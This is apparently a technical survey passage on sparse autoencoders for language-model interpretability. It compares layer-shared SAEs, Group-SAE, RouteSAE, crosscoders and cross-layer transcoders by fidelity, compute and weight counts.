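Sharing SAEs doesn't help with models that only their developer can run, because outsiders have no activations to feed into them. Gao and colleagues released their SAEs for open models, but an outsider couldn't have applied the one for GPT-4. The developer of a closed model can spread the cost of training SAEs only over its own staff. It also has to run the SAEs itself, which takes more compute as use grows. Monitoring every conversation with the wide Llama-sized suite would take about three times the compute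 for every token, however many people had shared the cost of training.

The benefits of sharing also vary by layer. Chanin's main tests and Gupte's detailed results for Gemma 2 2B come from layer 12, which is also the default layer in Chen and colleagues' experiments. If most users work at the same few layers, many people share the cost of those SAEs, while the SAEs for the remaining layers have few users to justify their cost.

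## Sharing one autoencoder among several layers

A shared SAE uses the same encoder and decoder weights for more than one layer and encodes each layer's activations separately. If layers 5 and 6 share an SAE, each token gives two activation vectors, two sets of active latents and two reconstructions. Latent 500 is the same latent at both layers, so there is no need to match dictionaries between them. The multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues is the extreme case, with one set of weights for the whole model. Crosscoders have separate weights for each layer and combine the layers into one set of latent activations, so they are not shared in this sense.

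Sharing one SAE of the usual width between two layers halves the number of weights to store and latents to describe. Running the SAE on both layers takes as much compute as running two separate SAEs, because it still requires two passes through the encoder. Training takes less compute only if the shared SAE is trained on fewer activations than the two separate SAEs would be in total.

### Grouping layers by angle

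*Group-SAE* trains one SAE for each group of similar layers. The method has four steps:

1. Run the language model on 10 million tokens. For every pair of layers, compute the average angular distance between their residual stream vectors $x$ and $y$ on the same token:
$$d(x,y) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}\right).$$
The distance is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 1 for opposite vectors.
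2. Start with every layer in its own group and keep merging the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the distance between their two most dissimilar layers.
3. For each possible number of groups, find the largest distance inside each group and average these over the groups. Choose the smallest number of groups for which the average is below 0.2.
4. Train one SAE per group. For each training token, take the activation from a randomly chosen layer of the group.

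The last layer stays outside the groups and needs its own SAE.

A distance of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees. Individual groups can exceed this threshold because it applies to the average across groups, and a group with a single layer counts as 0. In Pythia-160M, the method groups layers 0 and 1, leaves layer 2 alone, and groups layers 3 to 10 in adjacent pairs. The published averages imply that the distances within the five pairs range from about 0.19 to 0.25, with a mean of 0.215. The most distant pair, layers 7 and 8, differs by about 45 degrees and still shares an SAE.

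The angle between whole activation vectors is also only a rough guide to whether two layers have the same features. Suppose the same constant vector accounts for a share $w$ of the squared length at both layers, and the remaining parts are orthogonal to each other. The cosine between the layers is then $w$. With $w = 0.81$, the angular distance is only 0.2, even though the parts that vary from token to token are orthogonal. Subtracting each layer's mean before measuring the angle would remove this problem.

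### What grouping costs in fidelity

The experiments in *Group-SAE* cover three Pythia models. Every SAE is a TopK SAE trained on a billion residual stream activations, with 128 active latents and an expansion factor of 16. The researchers compared the grouped SAEs with a separate SAE for each layer and with two alternatives that used the same training compute as the grouped SAEs. One alternative used the same number of groups but made them as equal in size as possible. The other gave every layer its own, narrower SAE, with the same total number of latents as the grouped set.

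| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Groups, without the last layer | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Training compute saved | 42.5% | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| FVU, groups chosen by angle | 0.108 | 0.138 | 0.182 |
| FVU, evenly sized groups | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.189 |
| FVU, narrower SAE at each layer | 0.115 | 0.146 | 0.188 |
| Rise in prediction loss, groups chosen by angle | 6.01% | 5.94% | 6.43% |
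| Rise in prediction loss, evenly sized groups | 5.40% | 6.01% | 6.63% |
| Rise in prediction loss, narrower SAE at each layer | 7.37% | 7.10% | 8.10% |

Compared with full-width SAEs at every layer, grouping raised FVU by about 0.015 and added about 0.6 percentage points to the rise in prediction loss. Both are absolute differences; in relative terms, the grouped SAEs left roughly 9% to 16% more variance unexplained, because the separate ones must have had an FVU of about 0.09 to 0.17.

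Grouped SAEs did better than the narrower SAEs on both measures in all three models, most clearly on prediction loss. If the total number of latents for a model is fixed, sharing them among similar layers therefore seems better than dividing them between individual layers.

Evenly sized groups did better than groups chosen by angular distance in one case, the prediction loss of Pythia-160M. Both methods split the 11 layers into five pairs and one single layer, so they can differ only in which neighbours they pair. That choice changed the rise in loss by 0.6 percentage points, as much as grouping adds on average. The angle-based groups still had the lower FVU. Angular distance may be good at finding layers that one SAE can reconstruct, but it doesn't measure which errors the later layers are sensitive to.

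As the number of groups decreases, quality falls slowly until the average maximum distance reaches about 0.2, then faster. A single SAE for all the grouped layers requires the least compute and has the worst reconstruction and prediction loss. The researchers chose the 0.2 threshold from these same curves, so its success on the three Pythia models is not independent evidence that it would work for another model.

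Descriptions of the latents were about as accurate for grouped SAEs as for separate ones, as long as the average distance stayed below the threshold. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote and scored the descriptions for 64 random latents from each SAE. This is a weak test of what grouping loses, because Chanin found that even an SAE with random weights can score fairly high, and because sampling an SAE's latents cannot reveal features that have no latent.

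### Where the saving comes from

The saving is a little smaller than the table shows because the last layer has a separate SAE. With that SAE included, the grouped sets have 7, 10 and 7 SAEs instead of 12, 24 and 16. By the formula $A + LT$ from the section on costs, training compute then falls by about 37%, 52% and 50%. Sparse kernels would reduce the saving further, to about 32% for Pythia-1B, because they make $T$ smaller but don't change $A$.

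All of this saving comes from training on fewer activations. A separate SAE is trained on a billion activations from its own layer. A grouped SAE is trained on about a billion in total, which is about 500 million per layer for a group of two and 250 million for a group of four. Training it on a billion from every layer would take as much compute as training the SAEs it replaces.

Whether the smaller number matters depends on the feature. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000. A separate SAE trained on a billion tokens gets 10,000 examples of it. The shared SAE also gets 10,000 if the feature persists through all four layers of a group and keeps its direction, but only 2,500 if the feature exists at just one of them. Sharing therefore puts rare features found at only one layer at a disadvantage, and a separate SAE would be most useful for those features.

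The experiments don't compare grouping with training a full-width SAE on every layer for less time, which would show how much sharing itself contributes. For Pythia-1B, the six grouped SAEs used six billion activations in total, enough to give each of the 15 layers 400 million. Training on these would take no more compute than grouping, and the language model would have to process less text. If these briefly trained SAEs matched the grouped ones, sharing would save storage and labelling but offer no advantage in training. Starting each SAE from a neighbour's weights is another way to shorten training while keeping a dictionary for every layer.

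Savings in storage and labelling may be the better reason to share. If the layers of Llama 3.1 8B could be grouped as those of Pythia-1B were, 14 SAEs would replace 32. By the earlier Llama estimate, describing and scoring their latents would cost about $24,000 instead of $54,000. The encoders would use 15 GB of GPU memory instead of 34 GB, though running them at every layer would take as much computation as before.

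These figures apply only to the residual stream, the only site that *Group-SAE* tests. The outputs of neighbouring MLPs or attention blocks are separate additions to the stream, so there is less reason to expect one dictionary to fit both. If a suite has SAEs at all three sites and each site takes the same compute to train, halving the compute for the residual stream alone reduces the total by about a sixth.

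### Finding where a feature arises

Following a latent from layer to layer is easier within a group than with separate SAEs, because the researcher can apply the same SAE at each layer and look for the first layer where the latent is active. The latents of the grouped Pythia SAEs tend to be most active at one layer and somewhat active at its neighbours, with more spread in the larger models. A set of seven SAEs also has only six boundaries where latents need matching, compared with 11 when each layer of a 12-layer model has its own SAE.

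But a shared latent can hide a change that separate dictionaries would show. Suppose a feature has length 2 at both layer 5 and layer 6, and layer 6 turns its direction by 60 degrees. A shared SAE can use two latents for the feature, or one that points halfway between the two directions. The single latent is at 30 degrees to the feature at each layer, so by the earlier calculation it misses 25% of the feature's squared length at both. Its activation is also the same at both layers, so a researcher looking at the activations would conclude that layer 6 left the feature unchanged.

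A shared SAE may also use a single latent for two features if layer 6 writes a new feature whose direction is close to that of an older one. The new feature will then seem to have existed already at layer 5. Separate SAEs can make an old feature look new at layer 6, because their dictionaries may differ only through training noise. Neither kind of SAE reliably shows on its own where a feature comes from, and an experiment that changes the output of layer 6 would give stronger evidence in both cases.

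### Reading one layer per token

RouteSAE, the method that Shi and colleagues introduced, goes further by encoding only one layer for each token. A small component called a router adds up the residual stream vectors $x_i$ of all the layers it covers and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix, which gives one score per layer. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}\Big(W_{\text{router}} \sum_i x_i\Big), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i p_i, \qquad x_{\text{route}} = p_{i^*}\,x_{i^*}.$$

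A TopK SAE then encodes and reconstructs $x_{\text{route}}$, the vector from the layer with the highest probability, multiplied by that probability. Selecting the highest probability has no useful gradient, but multiplying by it lets the reconstruction error train the router along with the SAE.

Shi's team interprets a layer's probability as the likelihood that activation strength peaks there. But the training objective directly rewards only a small reconstruction error, which the router can achieve by selecting layers that are easy to reconstruct or by lowering the probabilities. Halving $p_{i^*}$ reduces the squared error to about a quarter even if the SAE's error relative to the vector's length stays the same. In practice the router gave the most weight to the shallowest and deepest of the available layers.

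The experiments used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which has 16 layers. RouteSAE covered layers 3 to 11, counting from 0, with one dictionary of 16,384 latents trained on about 100 million tokens. Its router has about 18,000 weights, compared with 67 million in the SAE. The single-layer baselines all used layer 11. The experiments also included a crosscoder on layers 3 to 11 and a control in which every layer had an equal chance of selection.

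RouteSAE's 22.5% advantage in interpretable features, described earlier, was measured with 64 active latents. GPT-4o also rated, from 1 to 5, how consistent the activating texts were for 100 latents from each SAE. RouteSAE scored above 4.4 at every level of sparsity, while the ordinary TopK SAE's score fell from just over 4.0 with 48 active latents to about 3.7 with 72. The control with random layers scored between the two. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training on several layers, regardless of which layer is selected for each token.

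RouteSAE reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than the TopK SAE, with a normalised error of about 0.18 compared with 0.15. Shi and his co-authors warn that such errors are not directly comparable when the SAEs receive different inputs. RouteSAE did slightly better on the test of the model's predictions, but that comparison has the same problem. For RouteSAE, the test replaced the activation at whichever layer the router selected, while for the baselines it always replaced the one at layer 11. The difference could come from which layer's activation was replaced rather than from the quality of the dictionary.

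These comparisons do not show that RouteSAE can replace a per-layer suite, because the baseline is a single SAE on a single layer. A suite covering layers 3 to 11 would have nine SAEs and about 147,000 latents in total. Many of those latents would be duplicates, but together they would probably still represent more features than one dictionary of 16,384 latents.

RouteSAE also loses most of the information about depth. In the phrase "more pounds than kilograms", the token "pounds" might activate both a latent for units of weight in a shallow layer and one for "more X than Y" in a deep layer. If the router selects layer 4, the active latents may include the unit of weight but not the comparison, and the reverse may be true if it selects layer 10. Either way, the researcher does not learn whether the unit of weight had faded by layer 10 or contributed to anything later.

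One could ignore the router and apply the SAE to all nine layers, as in ordinary sharing, but the activations would differ from those in training, which came only from selected layers and were scaled by the router's probabilities. Shi and colleagues also tried giving the SAE a weighted sum of all the layers' activations and found no clear benefit. They acknowledge that their method is not yet well suited to finding features that span several layers.

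### Sharing some of the weights

An intermediate design shares one encoder among all layers but gives each layer its own decoder. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) tested this design as a baseline in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. They replaced one layer's activation at a time with its reconstruction and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. On all eight language models, the shared encoder did worse than every other method, changing the predictions 17% to 20% more than separate TopK SAEs did.

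Kaneko and colleagues attribute this to the compromises involved in fitting a single encoder to several layers. The result is consistent with the poor performance of one SAE for all layers of a Pythia model. It provides little evidence about groups of two to four similar layers, where the compromises should be smaller.

Another design shares the whole dictionary but adjusts each layer's activations before encoding them. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, used it for four blocks of SDXL 1.0, an image-generation model. They rescale each block's output and pass it through a small adapter, which adds a learned correction. An adapter has about 41,000 weights, compared with 26 million for the SAE. The correction could map some directions that differ between blocks to a common one, so that a single latent can detect both.

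The shared dictionary had an average FVU of 0.400, compared with 0.492 for four separate SAEs, and needed 28.1 million parameters instead of 104.9 million. The FVU figures aren't directly comparable, because the separate SAEs came from earlier work on a version of the model that generates an image in one step, and Lei and Yao tested them in that setting. Their experiment shows that one dictionary can serve four blocks when each has its own adapter, but not that it is better than separate dictionaries trained on the same data, or that adapters would let larger groups of layers share a dictionary in a language model.

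### Larger language models

No one appears to have published a test of a shared SAE on a language model with more than 7 billion parameters. Lawson's team trained multi-layer SAEs on models up to Llama 3.2 3B, and Kaneko's team tested the shared encoder on models up to Gemma 2 2B. Kaneko's team also ran one experiment on Mistral 7B, but with a method that trains separate weights for each layer. *ScopeSAE* (2026), a more recent method, uses RouteSAE and a crosscoder as baselines and again tests them on layers 3 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct.

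Sharing may save more in deeper models. In all three Pythia models, the two most dissimilar layers in the grouped range are between 81 and 86 degrees apart. If the residual stream of an 80-layer model turned by a similar angle in total, each layer would turn it less, and more layers would fit into a group. The number of SAEs would then grow more slowly than the number of layers, contrary to the premise that the work of interpreting a model grows in proportion to its depth. The Pythia results are consistent with this, since the 12-layer and 16-layer models both needed six groups and the 24-layer model needed nine. But three small models are too few to establish a trend, especially as they also differ in width.

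With a larger group of layers, one dictionary would also have to hold more features. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs for larger language models need more latents to reach the same error, even at a single layer. If researchers widened each shared SAE in proportion to the number of layers in its group, the total number of latents would be the same as in a per-layer suite, and sharing would no longer reduce storage or labelling work.

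## Autoencoders trained on several layers at once

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect cross-layer superposition, in which a single feature is spread over the outputs of several layers. The vector that enters layer 6 of a transformer is the vector that entered layer 5 plus what layer 5 added. The two layers therefore receive similar inputs, and each can do part of the same computation. This is most natural when the model has more layers than the computation has steps.

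For example, suppose a model represents French legal text with a unit direction $d$, and the MLPs of layers 5 and 6 both detect such text. Layer 5 writes $2d + n$ and layer 6 writes $2d - n$, where $n$ is a unit vector orthogonal to $d$ that represents interference from other features that use the same neurons. The interference cancels when the outputs are added, so together the layers write $4d$. Separate SAEs on the two MLP outputs learn latents along $2d + n$ and $2d - n$, neither of which points along $d$. The cosine similarity between these latents is 0.6, so they would count as different under the cut-off of 0.7 that Delisle and Tan used.

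The residual stream contains the clean direction after layer 6, but the feature is repeated across layers. In a 26-layer model, SAEs on the residual stream would have one latent for it at layer 5, one at layer 6, and one at each of the 20 later layers if it persists. With the two MLP latents, that makes 24 latents for one feature.

Such duplicates also complicate circuits. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which two features are present at five consecutive layers, and the MLPs in the third and fourth layers combine them into a new feature. Per-layer SAEs would represent these three features with 13 latents, five for each original feature and three for the new one. Most of the arrows between those latents would show only that a feature persists. An ideal dictionary for all five layers would have three latents and two arrows.

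### Crosscoders

A crosscoder has separate encoder and decoder weights for each layer but only one set of latent activations. If $x_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, the basic form is

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each latent has a separate decoder direction at each layer, so it can represent a feature whose direction changes with depth. In the French example, one latent could write $2d + n$ at layer 5 and $2d - n$ at layer 6. A single SAE shared across layers can't do this.

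Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \|x_\ell - \hat{x}_\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \|W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|.$$

The penalty on a latent sums the lengths of its decoder vectors across layers. A latent with decoder vectors of length 1 at 16 layers has a penalty of $16\lambda$ per unit of activation, the same as 16 separate SAE latents. This makes the loss comparable to the summed losses of separate SAEs. Treating the 16 vectors as one long vector would reduce the penalty to $4\lambda$ and favour latents that span many layers.

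This form is acausal: a latent's activation depends on all the layers, so information from layer 20 can help to reconstruct layer 3. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones:

$$f^{\ell} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x_\ell + b^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}_{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,f^{\ell'} + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}.$$

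Lindsey's team trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which indicates that the layers share a lot of structure. But each crosscoder latent takes 18 times as much compute to train as an SAE latent, because it has weights at all 18 layers. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

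That loss measures how sparsely the latents describe each layer. Counting each latent once, however many layers it writes to, measures how sparsely they describe the whole model, and the crosscoder was clearly better on this second measure. A researcher who wants a short list of everything active on a token would therefore prefer the crosscoder, while one who works on a single layer gains little from it.

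Two restricted designs still required extra compute. Limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers gave results between those of separate SAEs and a full crosscoder, and no window size offered an especially good trade-off. The weakly causal design was slightly less compute-efficient than separate SAEs, and it needed about three to four times as many latents as the acausal design for similar performance. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that sparse kernels could make the weakly causal design more compute-efficient than separate SAEs, since most of its weights are in the decoders.

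In a sample of 50 latents from the acausal crosscoder, most had decoder vectors that peaked in length at one layer and were shorter before and after it, and many had substantial vectors at most layers. The vectors' directions were much more stable across layers than chance but still drifted considerably, even between layers where the vectors were long. This agrees with the evidence that features change direction as they pass through a model. These results do not establish cross-layer superposition, because one layer could create a feature and the next could amplify it.

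The team also trained a crosscoder whose latents read the input of a single MLP and reconstructed both that input and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three clear groups, which wrote only to the input, only to the output, or to both. Those that wrote only to the output are candidates for features that the MLP created. One of these responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents for particular words of this kind. Training a single crosscoder in this way is a more direct way to look for newly created features than comparing two separately trained dictionaries. However, Lindsey and colleagues call all their results preliminary and assessed the interpretability of the latents only informally.

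### Cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder describes what the layers contain, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) approximates what their MLPs compute. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as follows, where $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP:

$$f^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x_\ell), \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,f^{\ell'}.$$

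The loss is the squared error summed over the layers, plus the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|\,f^{\ell}_i\big),$$

where $W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}$ joins all the decoder vectors of a latent into one. The hyperbolic tangent never exceeds 1, so a strongly active latent costs about $\lambda$ regardless of how much it writes.

Ameisen's team trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the CLT's reconstruction. With the largest CLT, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

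CLTs did better on this test than separate transcoders with the same total number of latents, but the CLT in that comparison has about five times as many weights for the 17 layers of this model that have an MLP. Ameisen and colleagues consider the simpler circuits worth the substantial initial resources needed to train a CLT, but they stress that separate transcoders, or even the MLP's own neurons, can also give useful results.

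To study a particular prompt, the team adds back the CLT's errors and keeps the model's attention patterns fixed. The effect of one latent on the input of another is then linear, so the team can draw an attribution graph in which each latent's input is the sum of its incoming arrows. The graph can have millions of arrows. Removing the least influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. The graph shows what information attention moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to those tokens.

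CLTs make these graphs shorter because a latent at layer 1 can affect a latent at layer 10 directly. With separate transcoders or SAEs, the same influence might pass through a chain of latents that all represent one persistent feature. These direct connections can also leave out a real step. Suppose the MLP at layer 1 writes feature A, and the MLP at layer 5 reads A and writes feature B, which follows A on nearly every token. A faithful description would have one active latent at each layer. A CLT can use a single latent at layer 1 that writes A to the layer 1 output and B to the layer 5 output. This gives an equally good reconstruction and lowers the penalty from about $2\lambda$ to about $\lambda$, but the resulting graph omits the computation at layer 5.

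Lindsey and colleagues had warned that the causal description from such shortcuts probably differs from the actual causal structure of the model. Ameisen's team checked for such differences by changing latents in the original model and comparing the effects with those the graphs predicted. The effects were generally consistent with the predictions, with some deviations.

### How the number of weights grows

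One encoder or decoder matrix for a layer has $dM$ weights, where $d$ is the length of the activation vector and $M$ is the width. The number of such matrices depends on the design:

| Design | Latents in total | Encoder matrices | Decoder matrices | Matrices for 26 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs or transcoders | $LM$ | $L$ | $L$ | 52 |
| Acausal crosscoder | $M$ | $L$ | $L$ | 52 |
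| Weakly causal crosscoder or CLT | $LM$ | $L$ | $L(L+1)/2$ | 377 |

The latents of a CLT at layer 1 need $L$ decoder matrices, those at layer 2 need $L-1$, and so on down to one for the last layer. The sum is $L(L+1)/2$. With 26 layers that makes 351 decoder matrices, compared with 26 for separate transcoders. Including encoders, a CLT has

$$\frac{L + L(L+1)/2}{2L} = \frac{L+3}{4}$$

times as many weights as separate transcoders of the same width. The factor is 7.25 for 26 layers and 20.75 for 80 layers.

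A per-layer suite stays the same size relative to the language model as layers are added, but a CLT with a fixed number of latents per layer grows with the square of the depth, so its relative size increases. To avoid this, researchers would have to give each layer fewer latents as models get deeper. A 26-layer CLT has as many weights as a set of separate transcoders only if it has about 14% as many latents, which would be reasonable if most latents in the separate dictionaries were duplicates.

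### The multi-layer models of Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues trained weakly causal crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) alongside the single-layer SAEs of Gemma Scope 2. They used sparse kernels, so the number of arithmetic operations grew roughly linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically.

The decoders were still as large, so the team split their weights across many devices. The usual alternative gives each device its own copy of the weights and a different part of the data, but the devices then have to add up their gradients after every step. With hundreds of decoder matrices, this takes a lot of communication, so the team divided the data as little as possible.

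They also started from the weights of the single-layer SAEs and transcoders. These were trained with the Matryoshka method, which puts the most generally useful latents at the front of the dictionary, so the team could join the first parts of the dictionaries. Simply joining them produced many duplicate latents, so the team went through the layers in order. Whenever they selected a latent, they excluded the latents in later layers whose encoder directions best matched its decoder direction. They began training with a high target for the number of active latents and lowered it over 50,000 steps.

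After training, the decoder directions of a crosscoder initialised this way were still fairly similar to their starting values, so the single-layer dictionaries already contained much of what the crosscoder learned. The time saved in training the multi-layer models therefore also depended on having single-layer dictionaries first.

Even with these measures, the crosscoders cover only four layers of each model, at the same depths where the suite provides its full range of single-layer SAEs. Each crosscoder has between about 64,000 and a million latents. McDougall's team trained CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models. A CLT for the 62 layers of the 27B model would need 1,953 decoder matrices, and each would have to produce a longer activation vector than in the smaller models.

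The team compared attribution graphs built with the CLTs to graphs built with the single-layer transcoders. The CLT graphs generally had fewer nodes and arrows, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. The team also ranked latents by their influence on the instruction-tuned 1B model's prediction for a prompt that begins an acronym for "The National Data Authority". The CLT reached any given share of the total influence with fewer latents than the transcoders did. Adding a linear connection from each MLP's input to its output improved both designs.

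The published curve is for this one prompt, so it does not show how much the advantage varies across prompts. The comparison is good evidence that CLT graphs are easier to read, but it can't establish that they are more faithful to the model, because a CLT that skipped real intermediate steps would also produce a smaller graph.

### How many layers a latent depends on

A crosscoder latent can have long decoder vectors at many layers without drawing on all of those layers. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) compared the two properties in crosscoders trained on eight middle layers. They first defined norm coherence, which is the sum of a latent's decoder norms across the layers divided by the largest norm. It is 1 if the latent writes to only one layer and 8 if it writes equally to all eight.

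Functional coherence instead measures what a latent's activation depends on. For each layer, one sets that layer's input to zero, leaves the others unchanged, and records the average relative change $S_i^\ell$ in latent $i$. Then

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}.$$

If eight layers each contribute one-eighth of a latent's activation, removing any one of them changes the activation by 12.5%, and the functional coherence is 8. If one layer contributes seven-eighths and the other seven share the rest, the functional coherence is about 1.14, even when the decoder norms are all equal.

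In Pythia-410M, the crosscoder's average norm coherence was above 7, but its average functional coherence was about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that a typical latent effectively uses information from only two layers. A value of 2 can also arise when one layer contributes half of the activation and the other seven share the rest. In either case, the decoder norms greatly overstate how evenly the latents draw on the layers.

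Reading from few layers is a defect only if a latent should combine evidence from many. Every latent in a weakly causal crosscoder reads from one layer, so its functional coherence is exactly 1 by design, yet it can represent a feature that persists through all later layers. Low functional coherence is more worrying when several layers build a feature jointly, because the latent may depend on only one layer's contribution.

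Demou's team proposed two changes. Their low-rank factorisation ties a latent's weights at different layers together. It calculates the weight for coordinate $j$, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$ as

$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \text{Tr}\big(G^{(1)}_j\,G^{(2)}_i\,G^{(3)}_\ell\big),$$

where $G^{(1)}_j$, $G^{(2)}_i$ and $G^{(3)}_\ell$ are small matrices for the coordinate, the latent and the layer. All latents share the coordinate and layer matrices. When training adjusts a latent's own matrix, its directions at all eight layers change together. In an ordinary crosscoder, its weights at each layer are separate parameters.

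The other change is layer masking. For each token, training sets each layer's input to zero with a probability of 5%, but still requires the dictionary to reconstruct all eight layers. This masks at least one layer on about a third of tokens. A latent that depends on a single layer turns off when that layer is masked, which increases the reconstruction error, so training favours latents that can use several layers.

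The table compares the designs on four models. The F1 score measures how well the single best latent for each class identifies that class in six text-classification tasks.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, separate SAEs | 65.7 | 65.0 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| F1, ordinary crosscoder | 67.6 | 47.4 | 47.0 | 51.2 |
| F1, factorised, no masking | 78.3 | 74.3 | 78.4 | 81.9 |
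| F1, factorised and masked | 73.5 | 68.1 | 71.2 | 73.0 |
| Variance explained, separate SAEs | 92.6% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 87.0% |
| Variance explained, ordinary crosscoder | 87.0% | 98.6% | 96.9% | 78.1% |
| Variance explained, factorised, no masking | 93.6% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Variance explained, factorised and masked | 93.3% | 99.1% | 97.7% | 86.1% |

The ordinary crosscoder identified the classes much worse than separate SAEs on three of the four models. The factorised versions identified them better than the SAEs on every model. Their explained variance was about the same as the SAEs', although their squared error in Gemma 2 2B was roughly 30% higher.

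Masking roughly doubled the average functional coherence but lowered F1 scores by 5 to 9 points. Factorisation alone gave the best F1 scores, yet it left functional coherence near 2, about the same as in an ordinary crosscoder. This is evidence against the idea that crosscoders classify poorly because their latents depend on too few layers. The tied weights seem to help for some other reason. The rise in functional coherence is less surprising because masking trains the latents on almost the same test used to measure it.

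GPT-4o-mini classified many more latents as having a clear semantic meaning in the factorised and masked dictionaries than in the ordinary crosscoder. For Gemma 2 2B, the count was 3,319 of 16,384, compared with 405 in the ordinary crosscoder. For the other models, the increase was between threefold and thirteenfold. Demou and colleagues note that GPT-4o-mini does not always reliably distinguish a shared meaning from a shared grammatical role. They trained each version only once per model.

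The factorisation saves no memory in these comparisons because the team sized the small matrices to give the same number of weights as an ordinary crosscoder. Training took up to 10% longer. In a separate test on Pythia-410M, they cut the number of weights to an eighth. The squared error more than doubled with the factorisation above, but rose by only about 40% with a simpler one. If the simpler one did as well across all the layers of a large model, it could greatly reduce the computing resources needed to train them together, but the experiments cover only eight neighbouring layers.

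### Dividing the active latents among layers

Some layers of a CLT need more active latents than others. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, set a single limit on the number of latents active for each token across the whole model. Their method multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its joined decoder vectors, ranks the latents of all layers by this score, and keeps the top $K$, so each layer's share can vary from token to token.

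They tested it on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, with 32,768 latents per layer and 360 active latents per token. Both TopK designs in the table are CLTs. One keeps the top ten latents at each layer, and the other keeps the top 360 across all layers. The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the prediction that passes only through latents, not error terms.

| | Active latents | FVU | Dead latents | Replacement score |
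|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| TopK at each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 |

The comparison with TopK at each layer isolates the effect of the shared budget, which lowers the FVU by only 0.57 percentage points. The larger gap to JumpReLU may partly reflect how hard JumpReLU is to tune, since two-fifths of its latents died. The improvement in the replacement score, measured on 100 prompts, is more noticeable.

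The shared budget went mainly to the middle layers. With ten latents at each layer, the FVU was above 40% at layers 15 to 19 and below 4% at the last layer. With the shared budget, layer 16 averaged 14.4 active latents and the last layer 0.9. Reconstruction improved at 27 layers and got worse at the last nine. Separate training can't easily provide this benefit, because nobody knows in advance how many latents each layer should have on a given token.

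Zhuo's CLT has 94 billion weights across 36 encoder matrices and 666 decoder matrices, nearly twelve times as many weights as the language model. Separate transcoders of the same width would have 9.7 billion. At 16 bytes per weight, the CLT's weights and optimiser data would take about 1.5 terabytes of memory during training.

Sparse kernels are easy to use because the number of active latents is fixed. Zhuo and colleagues combined them with a way of dividing the weights among GPUs, based on design notes in a joint Neuronpedia post by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups. On 128 GPUs, a training step on 8,192 tokens fell from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, a 2.9-fold speedup. At that rate, training on 3.2 billion tokens would take about 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 14,000. The actual figure would be somewhat higher, because the method begins with 3,600 active latents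 per token and lowers that number over the first quarter of training.

In experiments by Zhuo's team, doubling the number of latents reduced FVU by only about 11%. If that trend continued, halving FVU would take around 75 times as many latents, or about 7 trillion weights. The team measured the trend only between 8,192 and 32,768 latents per layer and cites the cost of training as the reason for not going further.

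### Predicting the next layer's latents

Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning, the method that Kaneko and colleagues proposed, links the layers without connecting each one to all the others. Every layer has one encoder and one decoder, so the number of weights grows in proportion to depth. The decoder predicts the residual stream at the next layer instead of reconstructing its own. Training has two phases:

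1. All the layers learn to predict the next layer's activation vector, with 64 active latents. The last layer learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities.
2. With 32 active latents, training goes through the layers from last to first. Each layer's prediction passes through the encoder of the next layer, and the loss compares the resulting latents with the ones that the true activation produces.

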